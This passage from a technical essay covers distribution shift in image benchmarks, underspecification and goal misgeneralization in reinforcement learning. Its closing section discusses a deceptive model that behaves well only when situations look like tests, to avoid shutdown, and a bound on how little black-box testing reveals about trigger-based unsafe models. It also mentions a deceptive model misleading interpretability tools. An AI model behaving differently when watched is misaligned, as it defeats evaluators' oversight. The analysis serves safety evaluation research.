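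The paper works this out for a simple model in which true selection frequencies follow beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If $n$ workers judge each photograph, the true frequencies in the new test set follow a mixture:

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\;p_{\text{ImageNet}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\;p_{\text{Flickr}}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the shape of the Flickr distribution. If both are 2 and there are ten workers, the unfiltered Flickr pool supplies 29% of the mixture.

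Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 new workers judge each photograph. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original test photographs and 80.7% for the new ones, although in earlier measurements it had been slightly higher for the new ones. After correcting for the bias, the researchers estimated that only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. This estimate depends on the statistical model they fitted, but the original data also suggest that the bias contributed to the drop, because matching on five workers' judgments instead of ten widened it from 12 points to 14.

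The correction makes the models look better, but it also weakens the case for matched data. Gini and Galvani's districts had the right averages on the seven characteristics they matched, but the rebuilt ImageNet differed from the original on the one characteristic its builders tried to match, and their measurements didn't show the difference. A company that matched its films to hospital C's on a difficulty score from two or three radiologists could make the same mistake.

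### Tumor images from a new hospital

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten data sets with larger shifts of the kind practitioners face, including photographs from 323 wildlife cameras and satellite images from different regions and years. In one example, a model correctly classified land use in 55.3% of satellite images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa, although its training data included both regions.

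Camelyon17, the data set closest to hospital C's situation, contains 455,954 small images of tissue from breast cancer patients at five hospitals. The model must decide whether each image contains tumor tissue. The hospitals stain and scan their samples differently, and the training data includes no images from the hospital used for the final test.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained a range of networks on these images. Among networks that were 95% accurate on held-out images from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. This spread remained after averaging each network's accuracy over ten training runs. Data augmentation, which trains a network on randomly altered copies of its images, reduced the spread but didn't eliminate it.

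Unlabeled images from the new hospital can help a trained model adapt through self-learning, in which the model treats its own predictions on new inputs as labels. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) reports that this improved results on Camelyon17 but not on the satellite images or on RxRx1, a set of cell images. The paper suggests that the method needs one systematic change, such as a new hospital, whereas the other two test sets mix many sources.

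### Specialized training methods

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of training methods meant to generalize better than ordinary training, and each paper tended to report that its own method was the best. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of these methods with ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss on the training data. Its benchmark, DomainBed, has seven image collections, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one domain at a time, trained on the others and tested on the one held out. They trained 45,900 networks in total.

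A developer also has to choose settings for each method, such as how fast it learns. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three ways to choose them. The table gives the average accuracy over all seven collections, then the accuracy on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the link between a digit's color and its label changes between domains.

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training, all collections | Best specialized method, all collections | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | Best specialized method, Colored MNIST |
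|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 42.6% |
| Labeled data from the hidden domain | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's tests, no specialized method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average. With a larger network and careful tuning, ordinary training beat the best published results on all four datasets where they compared them.

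The three rows correspond to premises from earlier sections. The first assumes that the hidden domain resembles the training domains, and the second assumes that all the domains come from one meta-distribution. The third uses deployment labels. The second is more cautious than the first but gave worse results, mostly because of Colored MNIST, where leaving out a domain removes much of the evidence about how color varies.

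The 70.2% on Colored MNIST came from invariant risk minimization, a method for finding features on which the same classifier is best in every training domain. Its advantage of almost 12 points disappeared when the researchers chose its settings without labels from the hidden domain. Each specialized method rests on an assumption that something stays the same across domains, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call all of these assumptions untestable.

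In 2025, Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues cited earlier studies suggesting that no method consistently outperforms ordinary training on DomainBed and WILDS. Specialized methods do help with some shifts. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compared models trained on a version of Colored MNIST with a model given only gray digits, which therefore can't use color. With 500 training images, ordinary training scored 69.0% under the shift, a method that removes color information scored 74.5%, and the gray model scored 82.0%. With 2,000 images, ordinary training came within three points of the gray model. The paper argues that color is an easy case because it is a simple signal that changes strongly between domains, and that the subtler shifts in DomainBed can violate the conditions for removing such signals.

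*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports much larger gains over ordinary training, including 38.9% on Waterbirds, where a photograph's background usually indicates the type of bird, and 49.5% on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. But its method also uses a small number of unlabeled images from the deployment distribution. Most of the established methods in its comparison generalized poorly, and some did worse than ordinary training.

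### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues found the best evidence that ordinary test results predict performance under a shift. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor rules to modern networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on ordinary held-out data. On many data sets, the points fell almost exactly on a line, a pattern now known as "accuracy on the line". The line fits best when each accuracy $a$ is converted to the probit scale, $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

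| Training data | Shifted test data | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | Rebuilt test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photographs, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

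Training longer, or on a larger random sample of the same data, moved models along the line but not above it. More data from hospitals A and B would therefore help at hospital C only to the extent that it raised accuracy at A and B. The domain adaptation bound doesn't predict this regularity, because it allows accuracy after the shift to vary widely for a given held-out accuracy.

Recht and colleagues had already described a simple model that would produce such a line. Suppose the difficulty of an image is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. A model with skill $s$ classifies an image of difficulty $\tau$ correctly with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, which is the chance that $\tau$ plus a standard normal variable is below $s$. That sum is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2+1$, so the model's accuracy is

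$$a = \Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

On the probit scale, accuracy on any test set is a linear function of skill, so accuracies on any two test sets are linear functions of each other.

Suppose an older classifier scored 96% at hospitals A and B and 90% at C, a fall of 0.47 on the probit scale. If difficulty varies as much at C as at A and B, every classifier's score falls by the same 0.47. A new classifier that scores 98% at A and B should then score about 94.3% at C.

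This prediction requires labeled films from C to score the older classifier, and a hospital that has those films can usually test the new classifier on them directly. The line would be most useful if another organization held the labeled films and published only the scores. Without any labels from C, the line supports only the weaker conclusion that the classifier with the best held-out accuracy is probably also the best choice for C.

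Even that conclusion has exceptions, such as Camelyon17, where there is no line. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, $R^2$ was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when they matched the noise's correlations between pixels to those of real images. They also proved that a near-perfect line appears when each class has a Gaussian distribution and the shift moves the classes in a random direction. The theorem requires that direction to be independent of the models, and the line can fail to hold if someone chooses the direction with the models in mind. Independence is doubtful for a pneumonia classifier that relies on cues identifying the hospital, because moving to a new hospital changes those cues.

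Some methods use unlabeled data to estimate how well a model performs after a distribution shift. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods of this kind fail when groups in the data differ in a spurious correlation, an association that helps in training but doesn't hold elsewhere. When the groups were different categories of object, the methods ranked models fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

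### Do the benchmarks contain the harmful shifts?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, reject the inference that spurious correlations rarely matter because held-out and shifted accuracy rise together. That inference is based on the expectation that, if such correlations were common, models that exploit them would gain held-out accuracy and lose shifted accuracy. The researchers derive conditions under which a shift can reveal a model's reliance on spurious correlations, and show that the upward trend, called accuracy on the line, disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still display it. They conclude that these benchmarks leave out harmful shifts, and recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break old correlations.

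The argument shows that a benchmark with a clear line is a poor test of methods for removing spurious correlations. It doesn't show that harmful shifts are common, because a benchmark might also have a line if most real shifts are benign. Keeping only the data sets without a line would give a better stress test but a worse estimate of how often models fail.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched existing benchmarks for generalization failures that aggregate results hide. In one experiment, they trained 1,800 models to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones, using four public collections, and tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth. Across the models, the correlation between accuracy on held-out data and accuracy on the fifth collection was 0.86. The researchers then searched the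 fifth collection for a large subset on which the correlation was negative, and found 55,000 X-rays on which it was −0.60.

Average accuracy can hide such a pattern even when it affects most of the data. Suppose three quarters of the films in a dataset belong to one subset. A model that is right about 80% of that subset and 40% of the remaining films has an overall accuracy of 70%. A second model is less accurate on the subset, at 78%, but it is right about 60% of the remaining films, which raises its overall accuracy to 73.5%.

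The size of the largest such subset varied between data sets. The researchers required a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Shifted test data | Images or comments | Largest subset where better models do worse |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a fifth collection | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| Online comments about different groups | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| Camelyon17, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 |
| Camelyon17, fourth hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 |
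| Everyday objects from another collection | 2,656 | 800 |
| Wildlife photographs from a new location | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| Sketches, after training on other styles | 3,929 | 250 |

A search over so many subsets could find a negative correlation by luck, so the researchers chose each subset using some of the models and measured the correlation on others. The result also held when the two sets of models had different architectures. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so general difficulty doesn't explain the negative correlation.

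The cause is less certain. In the X-ray case, differences in labeling could produce the same pattern without any spurious correlation. If the fifth collection labels some films by a different convention, a model that has learned the training collections' convention better will disagree with those labels more often. This is plausible, because Cohen and colleagues found poor agreement between different labelings of the same chest X-rays. The check on the hardest images is evidence against random labeling errors but not against a systematic difference. Either explanation would be a problem for a hospital that chose a classifier by its average score. One version of the abstract of Salaudeen and colleagues' paper calls the positive correlation "often" an artifact of averaging, while the version in the conference proceedings has the weaker "can be".

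### When the correct answers change

Most of these benchmarks consist of images, and a picture of a goldfish shows a goldfish wherever someone takes it. In records about people, the correct prediction for the same inputs can change from place to place. In 2023, Jiashuo Liu and colleagues studied natural shifts in five collections of tabular data, such as census records, with about 86,000 model configurations. They found that conditional shift was the most common kind, and built a benchmark called WhyShift that identifies the kind of shift in each test. In one test, a model that predicts income from Californians' characteristics does worse in Puerto Rico, largely because people with the same characteristics have different incomes there.

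Not all earlier findings held for these data. In particular, held-out accuracy was a less reliable predictor of accuracy after the shift when the correct answers had changed. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard got better predictions for most other states by choosing a more varied sample of Californians, but no sample of Californians can show what a given education is worth in Puerto Rico. Liu and colleagues suggest finding out where the answers differ and collecting more data, or additional variables, for those cases.

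### Diverse training data

In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions on about 400 million pairs from the web. It recognized sketches and other unusual depictions of ImageNet's classes far better than ImageNet-trained networks with similar held-out accuracy. This put it well above the line relating those networks' held-out accuracy to their accuracy on shifted images.

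In 2022, Alex Fang and colleagues examined five possible reasons for CLIP's greater robustness: the size of the training set, the variety of its images, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts in testing, and the loss function. To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for several hundred thousand ImageNet photographs and trained a CLIP-style model on the pairs. That model was no more robust than an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Variety in the training images explained nearly all of CLIP's improvement.

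This is the strongest evidence from benchmarks that the choice of training data can help a model stay accurate after a shift. It favors broad coverage over a representative sample, since a larger random sample of the same photographs only moves a model along the existing line relating accuracy on the original test to accuracy on the shifted one. But a collection as large as CLIP's may already include sketches, in which case a test on sketches isn't much of a shift.

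Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this possibility twice. In 2023, they removed the web images that most resembled the test images, until the rest were no closer to the test images than ImageNet's training photographs. CLIP trained on the remaining images did worse on some tests but still performed well overall, so near-copies of test images weren't the main cause of its performance. In 2024, they removed whole styles, leaving only natural photographs, and models trained on these did much worse on drawings and other renditions. The results suggest that varied training data helps largely because it includes the kind of case that comes up later, even if no single training image is close to the test image. By the same reasoning, films from many hospitals would help at hospital C if some of those hospitals resembled it.

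It is hard to determine what counts as a shift for recent models. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on the subsets where better classifiers had done worse. The correlations were positive, between 0.62 and 1.00. They warn against interpreting this as robustness, because the models had no specific training on either half of the benchmark, or may have seen both halves on the web. Either way, the benchmark's split does not match the models' training distribution.

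*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) doesn't need such a split because it tests directly for errors caused by spurious correlations. The best vision-language model it tested answered 37.9% of the questions correctly. That result may not apply to models available in late 2026, but it shows that very large training sets hadn't removed the problem by mid-2025. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen criticizes the field's trend toward assuming that standard training on very large data sets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

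### Equal test results, different models

A developer who follows every recommendation about data may still not know which model training will produce. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of one network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. The copies' held-out accuracy was about 76%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On pixelated versions of the test photographs, the standard deviation of their accuracy was about 2.4 points.

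D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, because many models fit the training data equally well and nothing in the data determines which one the developer gets. They found similar effects in models for language and medical records. They also trained several copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The copies did about equally well on photographs from the kinds of camera in the training data, but their performance varied more on photographs from a kind that was missing from it.

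*How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (Shi, Torr and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the cause with an experiment on images that each combine a handwritten digit with a photograph. In training, a 0 always appears with a car and a 1 always appears with an airplane, so a model can get every label right using either half. In the shifted data, the pairs are random. The researchers froze all but the last layer of each trained network, then refitted that layer on a small amount of labeled shifted data.

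Even after refitting, a network that had learned from labels identified the photograph only 51.5% of the time, which is about chance. It had learned the simpler digit and retained almost nothing about the photograph. Three self-supervised networks, which learn to represent images without labels, averaged 86.1% after refitting but would have scored about 51% before it. All the networks had the same training images, and the labels never indicated which half of the image mattered. The self-supervised networks had kept information about the photograph, but they needed labels from the new conditions to use it.

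Underspecification also means that a model's good record in use may not apply to a retrained version. Suppose the classifier has worked well at hospital C for a year, and the company then retrains it on the same films with a new random seed. The new version could have the same held-out accuracy as the old one but a different error rate at C. The company's tests wouldn't detect that difference, so the hospital would have to test the classifier again.

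### Benchmarks as samples of shifts

Applying these results to a new deployment requires treating a benchmark's shifts as a sample of the shifts that occur in deployment. If hospital C's shift were exchangeable with the ten in WILDS, and all the performance drops were measured on the same scale, the largest of the ten drops would be an upper limit on C's drop with probability 10/11, or about 91%.

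Koh and colleagues included only data sets where the shift caused a large drop in performance, which ruled out others such as records of police stops and scenes from driving. WILDS includes Amazon reviews with a shift between users, but not between product categories or over time, because those shifts hardly reduced accuracy. WILDS therefore can't be used to estimate how often shifts are harmful. If this were the only selection, the largest drop in WILDS would be a cautious upper limit on the drop to expect from other shifts. But Koh and colleagues also required that each problem seem possible to solve, which may have excluded the worst shifts, so the direction of the overall bias is unknown.

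Other benchmarks also have selection problems. DomainBed uses existing datasets, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubt that some of them are realistic. They point out that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would label a few cartoons.

A benchmark can still provide counterexamples. Camelyon17 refutes the claim that 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ensures good accuracy at the next one, regardless of how its makers chose the hospitals. A benchmark can also show which of two methods does better on the shifts it contains. An upper limit on the classifier's error at hospital C would require something closer to Neyman's design, with a list of the hospitals that might buy the classifier, a random sample of them, and labeled films from each sampled hospital.

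## Goal misgeneralization and data that cannot tell goals apart

A classifier that fails after a shift gives wrong answers, but a system that takes actions can also fail by skillfully doing something its developers never wanted. Most experiments on this kind of failure use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions in an environment and training makes rewarded actions more likely.

### Two definitions

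Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent earns little reward under new conditions because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different goal. To decide whether an agent is pursuing anything at all, they compare two explanations of its path $\tau$. Either the agent is heading for some goal, or it is reacting in fixed ways to whatever is in front of it. The definition applies if the reward is low and the goal explanation makes the path more probable:

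$$p_{\text{goal}}(\tau) > p_{\text{reaction}}(\tau)$$

The calculation compares two averages, one over many possible goals and the other over many possible sets of reactions. The researchers tried it on a simple grid where the target had moved. Paths to the target's old location had a more than 99.9% probability of being goal-directed, compared with about 7% for paths that mostly wandered. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in their video games the researchers inferred the goal from the agent's behavior.

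In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extend the idea to any learning system. They also require that the model be capable of the intended task in the new conditions, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to do that task well. Otherwise, they would call the failure a loss of capability. Under both definitions, a "goal" describes the model's behavior, and the model need not represent it internally.

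In one example from Shah and colleagues, an agent in a three-dimensional world must visit colored spheres in an order that changes from game to game. It is rewarded for each correct sphere and penalized for each wrong one. In training, a partner that visited the spheres in the correct order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. Shah and colleagues then substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner around the obstacles and was penalized repeatedly, doing far worse than an agent that moved at random. Its inputs included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to detect the problem.

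When the researchers turned the same agent's view upside down, it lost its competence, getting stuck in one place and earning roughly zero reward. Neither failure came from a wrongly specified reward, since the agent had never been rewarded for following its partner. It scored badly on a correct reward, whereas an agent with a wrongly specified reward scores well while doing something undesirable.

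Shah and colleagues also apply their definition to the pneumonia model that Zech and colleagues tested in Indiana, and suggest that its goal was to detect the hospital. This is only partly right, because the model must also have learned something about lungs. All the Indiana X-rays came from one hospital network, so a model that recognized only the hospital could have done no better than chance there, and the real model did much better.

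### CoinRun

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right end, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

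An agent that pays no attention to the coin will sometimes touch it by accident. To measure how often, the researchers made the coin invisible. In their graph of failure rates, which gives no exact figures, the agent missed visible coins less often than invisible ones. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned nearly the same reward over 1,000 games whether or not it could see the coin. The coin therefore influenced the agent slightly in the first experiment and little, if at all, in the second.

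When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably, and randomizing more levels helped further. In the other experiment, placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough. The original 100,000 levels varied a great deal in their layouts and obstacles, but not in the coin's position, the one feature that separates "get the coin" from "go to the end".

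"Go to the end" is ambiguous, since the agent might have learned to move right or to reach the wall. The researchers therefore built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. It reached that wall 114 times and kept going every time, so moving right describes its behavior better. The network's critic, the part that predicts future reward and guides training, gave its highest predictions just before the wall. In a test on 950 images, its predictions were no higher when a coin was visible. The training levels were compatible with at least three goals (getting the coin, moving right and reaching the wall), and the part of the network that chooses actions had learned a different wrong goal from the critic.

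### The argument from identical scores

CoinRun illustrates a general argument:

1. Two goals call for the same behavior in every training case.
2. Training scores depend only on behavior in those cases.
3. The scores therefore can't favor an agent with one goal over an agent with the other.
4. Which goal the agent learns therefore depends on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some rules rather than others that fit equally well.

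This is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described, applied to goals.

Two goals rarely agree perfectly across large, varied data, but the argument needs only approximate agreement. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves this for an intended goal and a proxy, meaning another goal that usually calls for the same behavior. In the paper, a level is "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still do badly on the intended goal. Suppose that 1% of training levels are distinguishing and that an agent's score on each level is between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the other 99% of levels and at most 1 point on each distinguishing level, so its average score is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Real training never reaches the exact optimum, and if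 it stops within 0.02 of the best score, it may produce this agent. If 90% of levels are distinguishing in deployment, and the agent loses more than half a point on each, its average score will be more than 0.45 below the best possible.

The theorem shows only that such an outcome is possible, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents in three kinds of maze. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, the mouse kept going to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of the training mazes. A task with keys and chests also needed about 10% distinguishing levels, and a maze with cheese on a dish needed about 1%. A smaller share of distinguishing levels was still enough to identify the intended goal, but the agents learned the proxy.

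In most training, scores depend only on behavior, but developers can change this. Many already add a penalty for large weights, which can favor one of two networks that behave identically. Shah and colleagues suggest examining a model's internal computations and selecting models that produce good outputs for good reasons, though they note that a deceptive model might also cause the tools for examining it to give misleading results. Either change could distinguish between goals that fit the training cases equally well, but the basis for preferring one goal would come from the developer's choice of score, not from the training cases.

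If the goals agree everywhere and only behavior counts, the scores can't separate two fully trained agents, even with a million more levels of the same kind. Scores can still differ during training, because a half-trained agent may find one goal easier to make progress on. Langosco and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for an agent's behavior in a game that rewarded it for opening chests, each of which required one key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them nearly always led to rewards later. When the researchers made keys twice as common as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest.

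The best evidence that inductive bias decides the outcome comes from another of their mazes. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Both "go to the line" and "go to the yellow thing" fit the training data perfectly, but the agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This shows that a perfect training record is no reason to expect one goal rather than the other. The argument doesn't predict failure, since a developer who wanted yellow objects would have been pleased with this agent.

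Predicting which goal a model will learn would require a theory of what training favors. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. Such measurements could eventually support predictions about goals, but they would describe the learning method as well as the data. What training favors can also affect a model's behavior on unrelated tasks, as when narrow training on bad behavior leads to emergent misalignment.

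### Broader data

To add training cases in which the goals lead to different behavior, developers need to know which features to vary. The CoinRun researchers, who made such cases 2% of their levels, knew in advance that the coin's position was the problem. Shah and colleagues point out that training always leaves many features of the world constant, and that nobody can list them all. In their hypothetical example, an assistant learns before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a woman's meetings with friends, which she always holds in restaurants. Records of her past meetings could not show whether the assistant has learned "book what she prefers" or "book a restaurant".

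A language model may be able to spot some of these ambiguities. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) described a maze task to GPT-4 in which the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 identified that the agent couldn't distinguish the cheese from its location. They then placed the cheese anywhere in the maze, recorded the agent's attempts to reach it, and used GPT-4 to judge which attempts were better. They turned these preferences into a new reward and continued training the agent with it on the original mazes.

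This improved generalization in seven of ten versions of the task, which differed in how far the cheese could be from the corner. It didn't help when the cheese was always in exactly the same place, as the argument from identical scores predicts. The new reward may well have captured the difference between the cheese and the corner, but in those mazes going to one always meant going to the other.

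### Minimax-regret training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested minimax-regret training, which automatically searches for cases that tell goals apart. An agent's regret on a level is the best possible score minus the agent's score. A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. The training adds an adversary that picks the levels with the highest regret, so it keeps presenting mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to find it.

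If this training fully succeeds, it limits the agent's regret on every level. An agent that can see which level it is in could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. An agent within 0.02 of that optimum therefore has a regret of at most 0.02 on every level, and on any mix of levels it could meet in deployment. This limit doesn't depend on how common each kind of level was in the original data.

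In practice, the method helped but didn't always succeed. In the maze with cheese in the corner, every version worked when only 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing, a tenth of what ordinary training needed. The most advanced version worked in all three environments even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing, but it used the exact best score for each level, which developers usually don't know. When the adversary had to estimate the best score from the agent's own past results, one version did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests environment. If the agent has never done well on a level, its past results understate the best possible score, so the adversary underestimates the regret.

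The method also requires a way to generate distinguishing levels and a reward that is correct in them. When the underlying data contained no distinguishing levels, the method succeeded only if the adversary could create them by editing other levels. The guarantee covers only levels the adversary can search, so it doesn't cover a change in conditions, such as a pandemic, that nobody has programmed into the simulator.

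### Simple goals and requests for help

Langosco and colleagues expect that a proxy will often be easier to learn than the goal it stands in for, so training's tendency to find simple rules doesn't ensure that a model learns the intended goal. For example, an agent can learn to move right without learning to recognize a coin. It is more plausible that the intended goal is the simplest rule for language models, which learn a great deal about what people want before anyone trains them for a task, but even clear instructions don't always make them follow that goal. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of evaluating expressions such as "j + o − 6". Each example had exactly two unknowns, and the model had to ask the user for both. The prompt also told the model to give the answer once it knew all the values. When the expression was "6 + 2",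 Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering. Its behavior fit the goal of always asking something first, which worked in all ten examples.

An agent could also ask a supervisor for help when a situation looks unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. The supervisor was a second agent, trained with the coin in random places, which took over for one step whenever the first agent asked. They tested five measures of how unsure the first agent was about its next move, as well as a program that detects unusual observations. Across 1,000 levels, every method did better than no help.

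However, no method did better than asking at random moments. Agents that asked when they were unsure mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall, when they had already passed the coin. They rarely asked when they came to a coin in the middle of a level, even though the coin's position was what differed from training.

To find out why, the researchers trained two helpers on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask for help. The helper that saw the screen asked 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The helper that saw only the agent's internal representation asked less often when a coin was visible (6.1%) than when none was (13.4%), and seemed to respond to ledges instead. This suggests that the agent's internal representation contained no information about the coin. Similarly, Shi and colleagues had found that image classifiers retained almost nothing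 about the half of the picture they didn't need during training. If the agent has no concept of a coin, it is also less clear that it meets Shah and colleagues' condition that it can be quickly retrained for the intended task.

Shah and colleagues suggest training many models that all fit the data and deferring to a human when they disagree. This helps if the models differ, as D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies of one network did on unusual images. But in CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues saw the same failure across random seeds. If every agent runs to the right, there is no disagreement to trigger a deferral to a human.

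### Why a perfect miniature can favor the wrong rule

Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine that leaves a mark on each film. In 99.9% of the hospital's films, the mark is present exactly when the patient has pneumonia. A classifier that uses only the mark therefore errs on 0.1% of films. Another classifier uses the appearance of the lungs and errs on 4% of films, whether or not they have the mark.

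| Share of training films where mark and disease disagree | Mistakes by the mark classifier in 10,000 films | Mistakes by the lung classifier in 10,000 films |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (perfect miniature) | 10 | 400 |
| 4% | 400 | 400 |
| 50% (deliberately unbalanced) | 5,000 | 400 |

With a perfect miniature, training to minimize mistakes would select the wrong rule, the mark classifier, because it makes fewer mistakes than the lung classifier on representative data. If the hospital then starts using the portable machine for everyone, every film will have the mark, and the mark classifier will report pneumonia in every patient. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, the mark classifier will be wrong 95% of the time, while the lung classifier's error rate will still be 4%.

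The same reasoning applies to agents. If the coin is away from the end in 0.1% of real levels, the same will be true in a perfect miniature. In the mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, ordinary training needed between 1% and 10% of levels to be ones that distinguished the goals, so a miniature would probably contain too few.

Unbalanced data also have drawbacks. To collect 5,000 films where the mark and the disease disagree, the hospital would have to search through about five million ordinary ones or have patients X-rayed on the other machine. It would also need a separate random sample of films to estimate the classifier's current error rate. And as long as nothing changes, the mark classifier is the better product, making a fortieth as many errors as the other classifier. The case for unbalanced data depends on expecting that the link between mark and disease may break, and the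 hospital can't tell from the films whether it will.

### When the distinguishing feature is the test itself

A language model could learn the goal "do what the developers want" or the goal "do what the developers want when the situation looks like training or a test". Both goals lead to the same behavior in all such situations. Adding more languages, tasks and kinds of user to the data doesn't distinguish them if the additions still look like tests. Shah and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a deceptive model behaves exactly like the intended one throughout training because it expects developers to shut it down if it misbehaves.

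Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how little testing can reveal about such a model. The setting has a safe model and an unsafe one that give the same outputs except on certain trigger inputs. Triggers make up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of test cases and at least a share $\delta$ of real use. On triggers, the unsafe model's expected loss is higher by $L$. An evaluator draws $m$ independent test cases, sees only the model's outputs and estimates its average loss in deployment. For any method of estimation, the expected error on at least one of the two models is

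$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\hat R - R_{\text{deployment}}\big| \;\ge\; \frac{\delta L}{4}\,(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

The chance of drawing no trigger in $m$ tests is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. If no trigger is drawn, the two models produce identical results, so the evaluator must give the same estimate for both. But their real losses differ by at least $\delta L$, so the two errors sum to at least $\delta L$ and average at least $\delta L/2$. This argument gives a bound with a 2 in place of the 4, so Srivastava's constant is conservative.

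Suppose that triggers make up 1 in 10,000 test cases but half of real use, and that the unsafe model's loss on them is 0.8 higher than the safe model's. Its deployment loss is then 40 percentage points higher. The lower bound on the expected error is 9 points after 1,000 tests, 3.7 points after 10,000, and 0.5 points after 30,000. If no test case is ever a trigger, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the bound stays at 10 points however many tests the evaluator runs.

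If triggers make up 1 in 1,000 test cases, about 3,000 tests give a 95% chance of including at least one, by the rule of three. One is enough in Srivastava's setting because the unsafe model's output on a trigger always shows that it is unsafe, but a real failure may be harder to recognize.

This is a worst-case theorem, so it doesn't show that any actual model behaves this way. It also assumes that the evaluator samples tests at random. The paper's bound for evaluators who choose each test based on earlier answers is far weaker. With 1,000 tests and the same values of $\varepsilon$ and $L$, it is about 0.002 points, because its proof uses triggers that are as rare in deployment as in testing. Skilled testers might therefore do much better than random sampling. Srivastava also analyzes evaluators who can measure a model's internal state, but that method needs samples from deployment.

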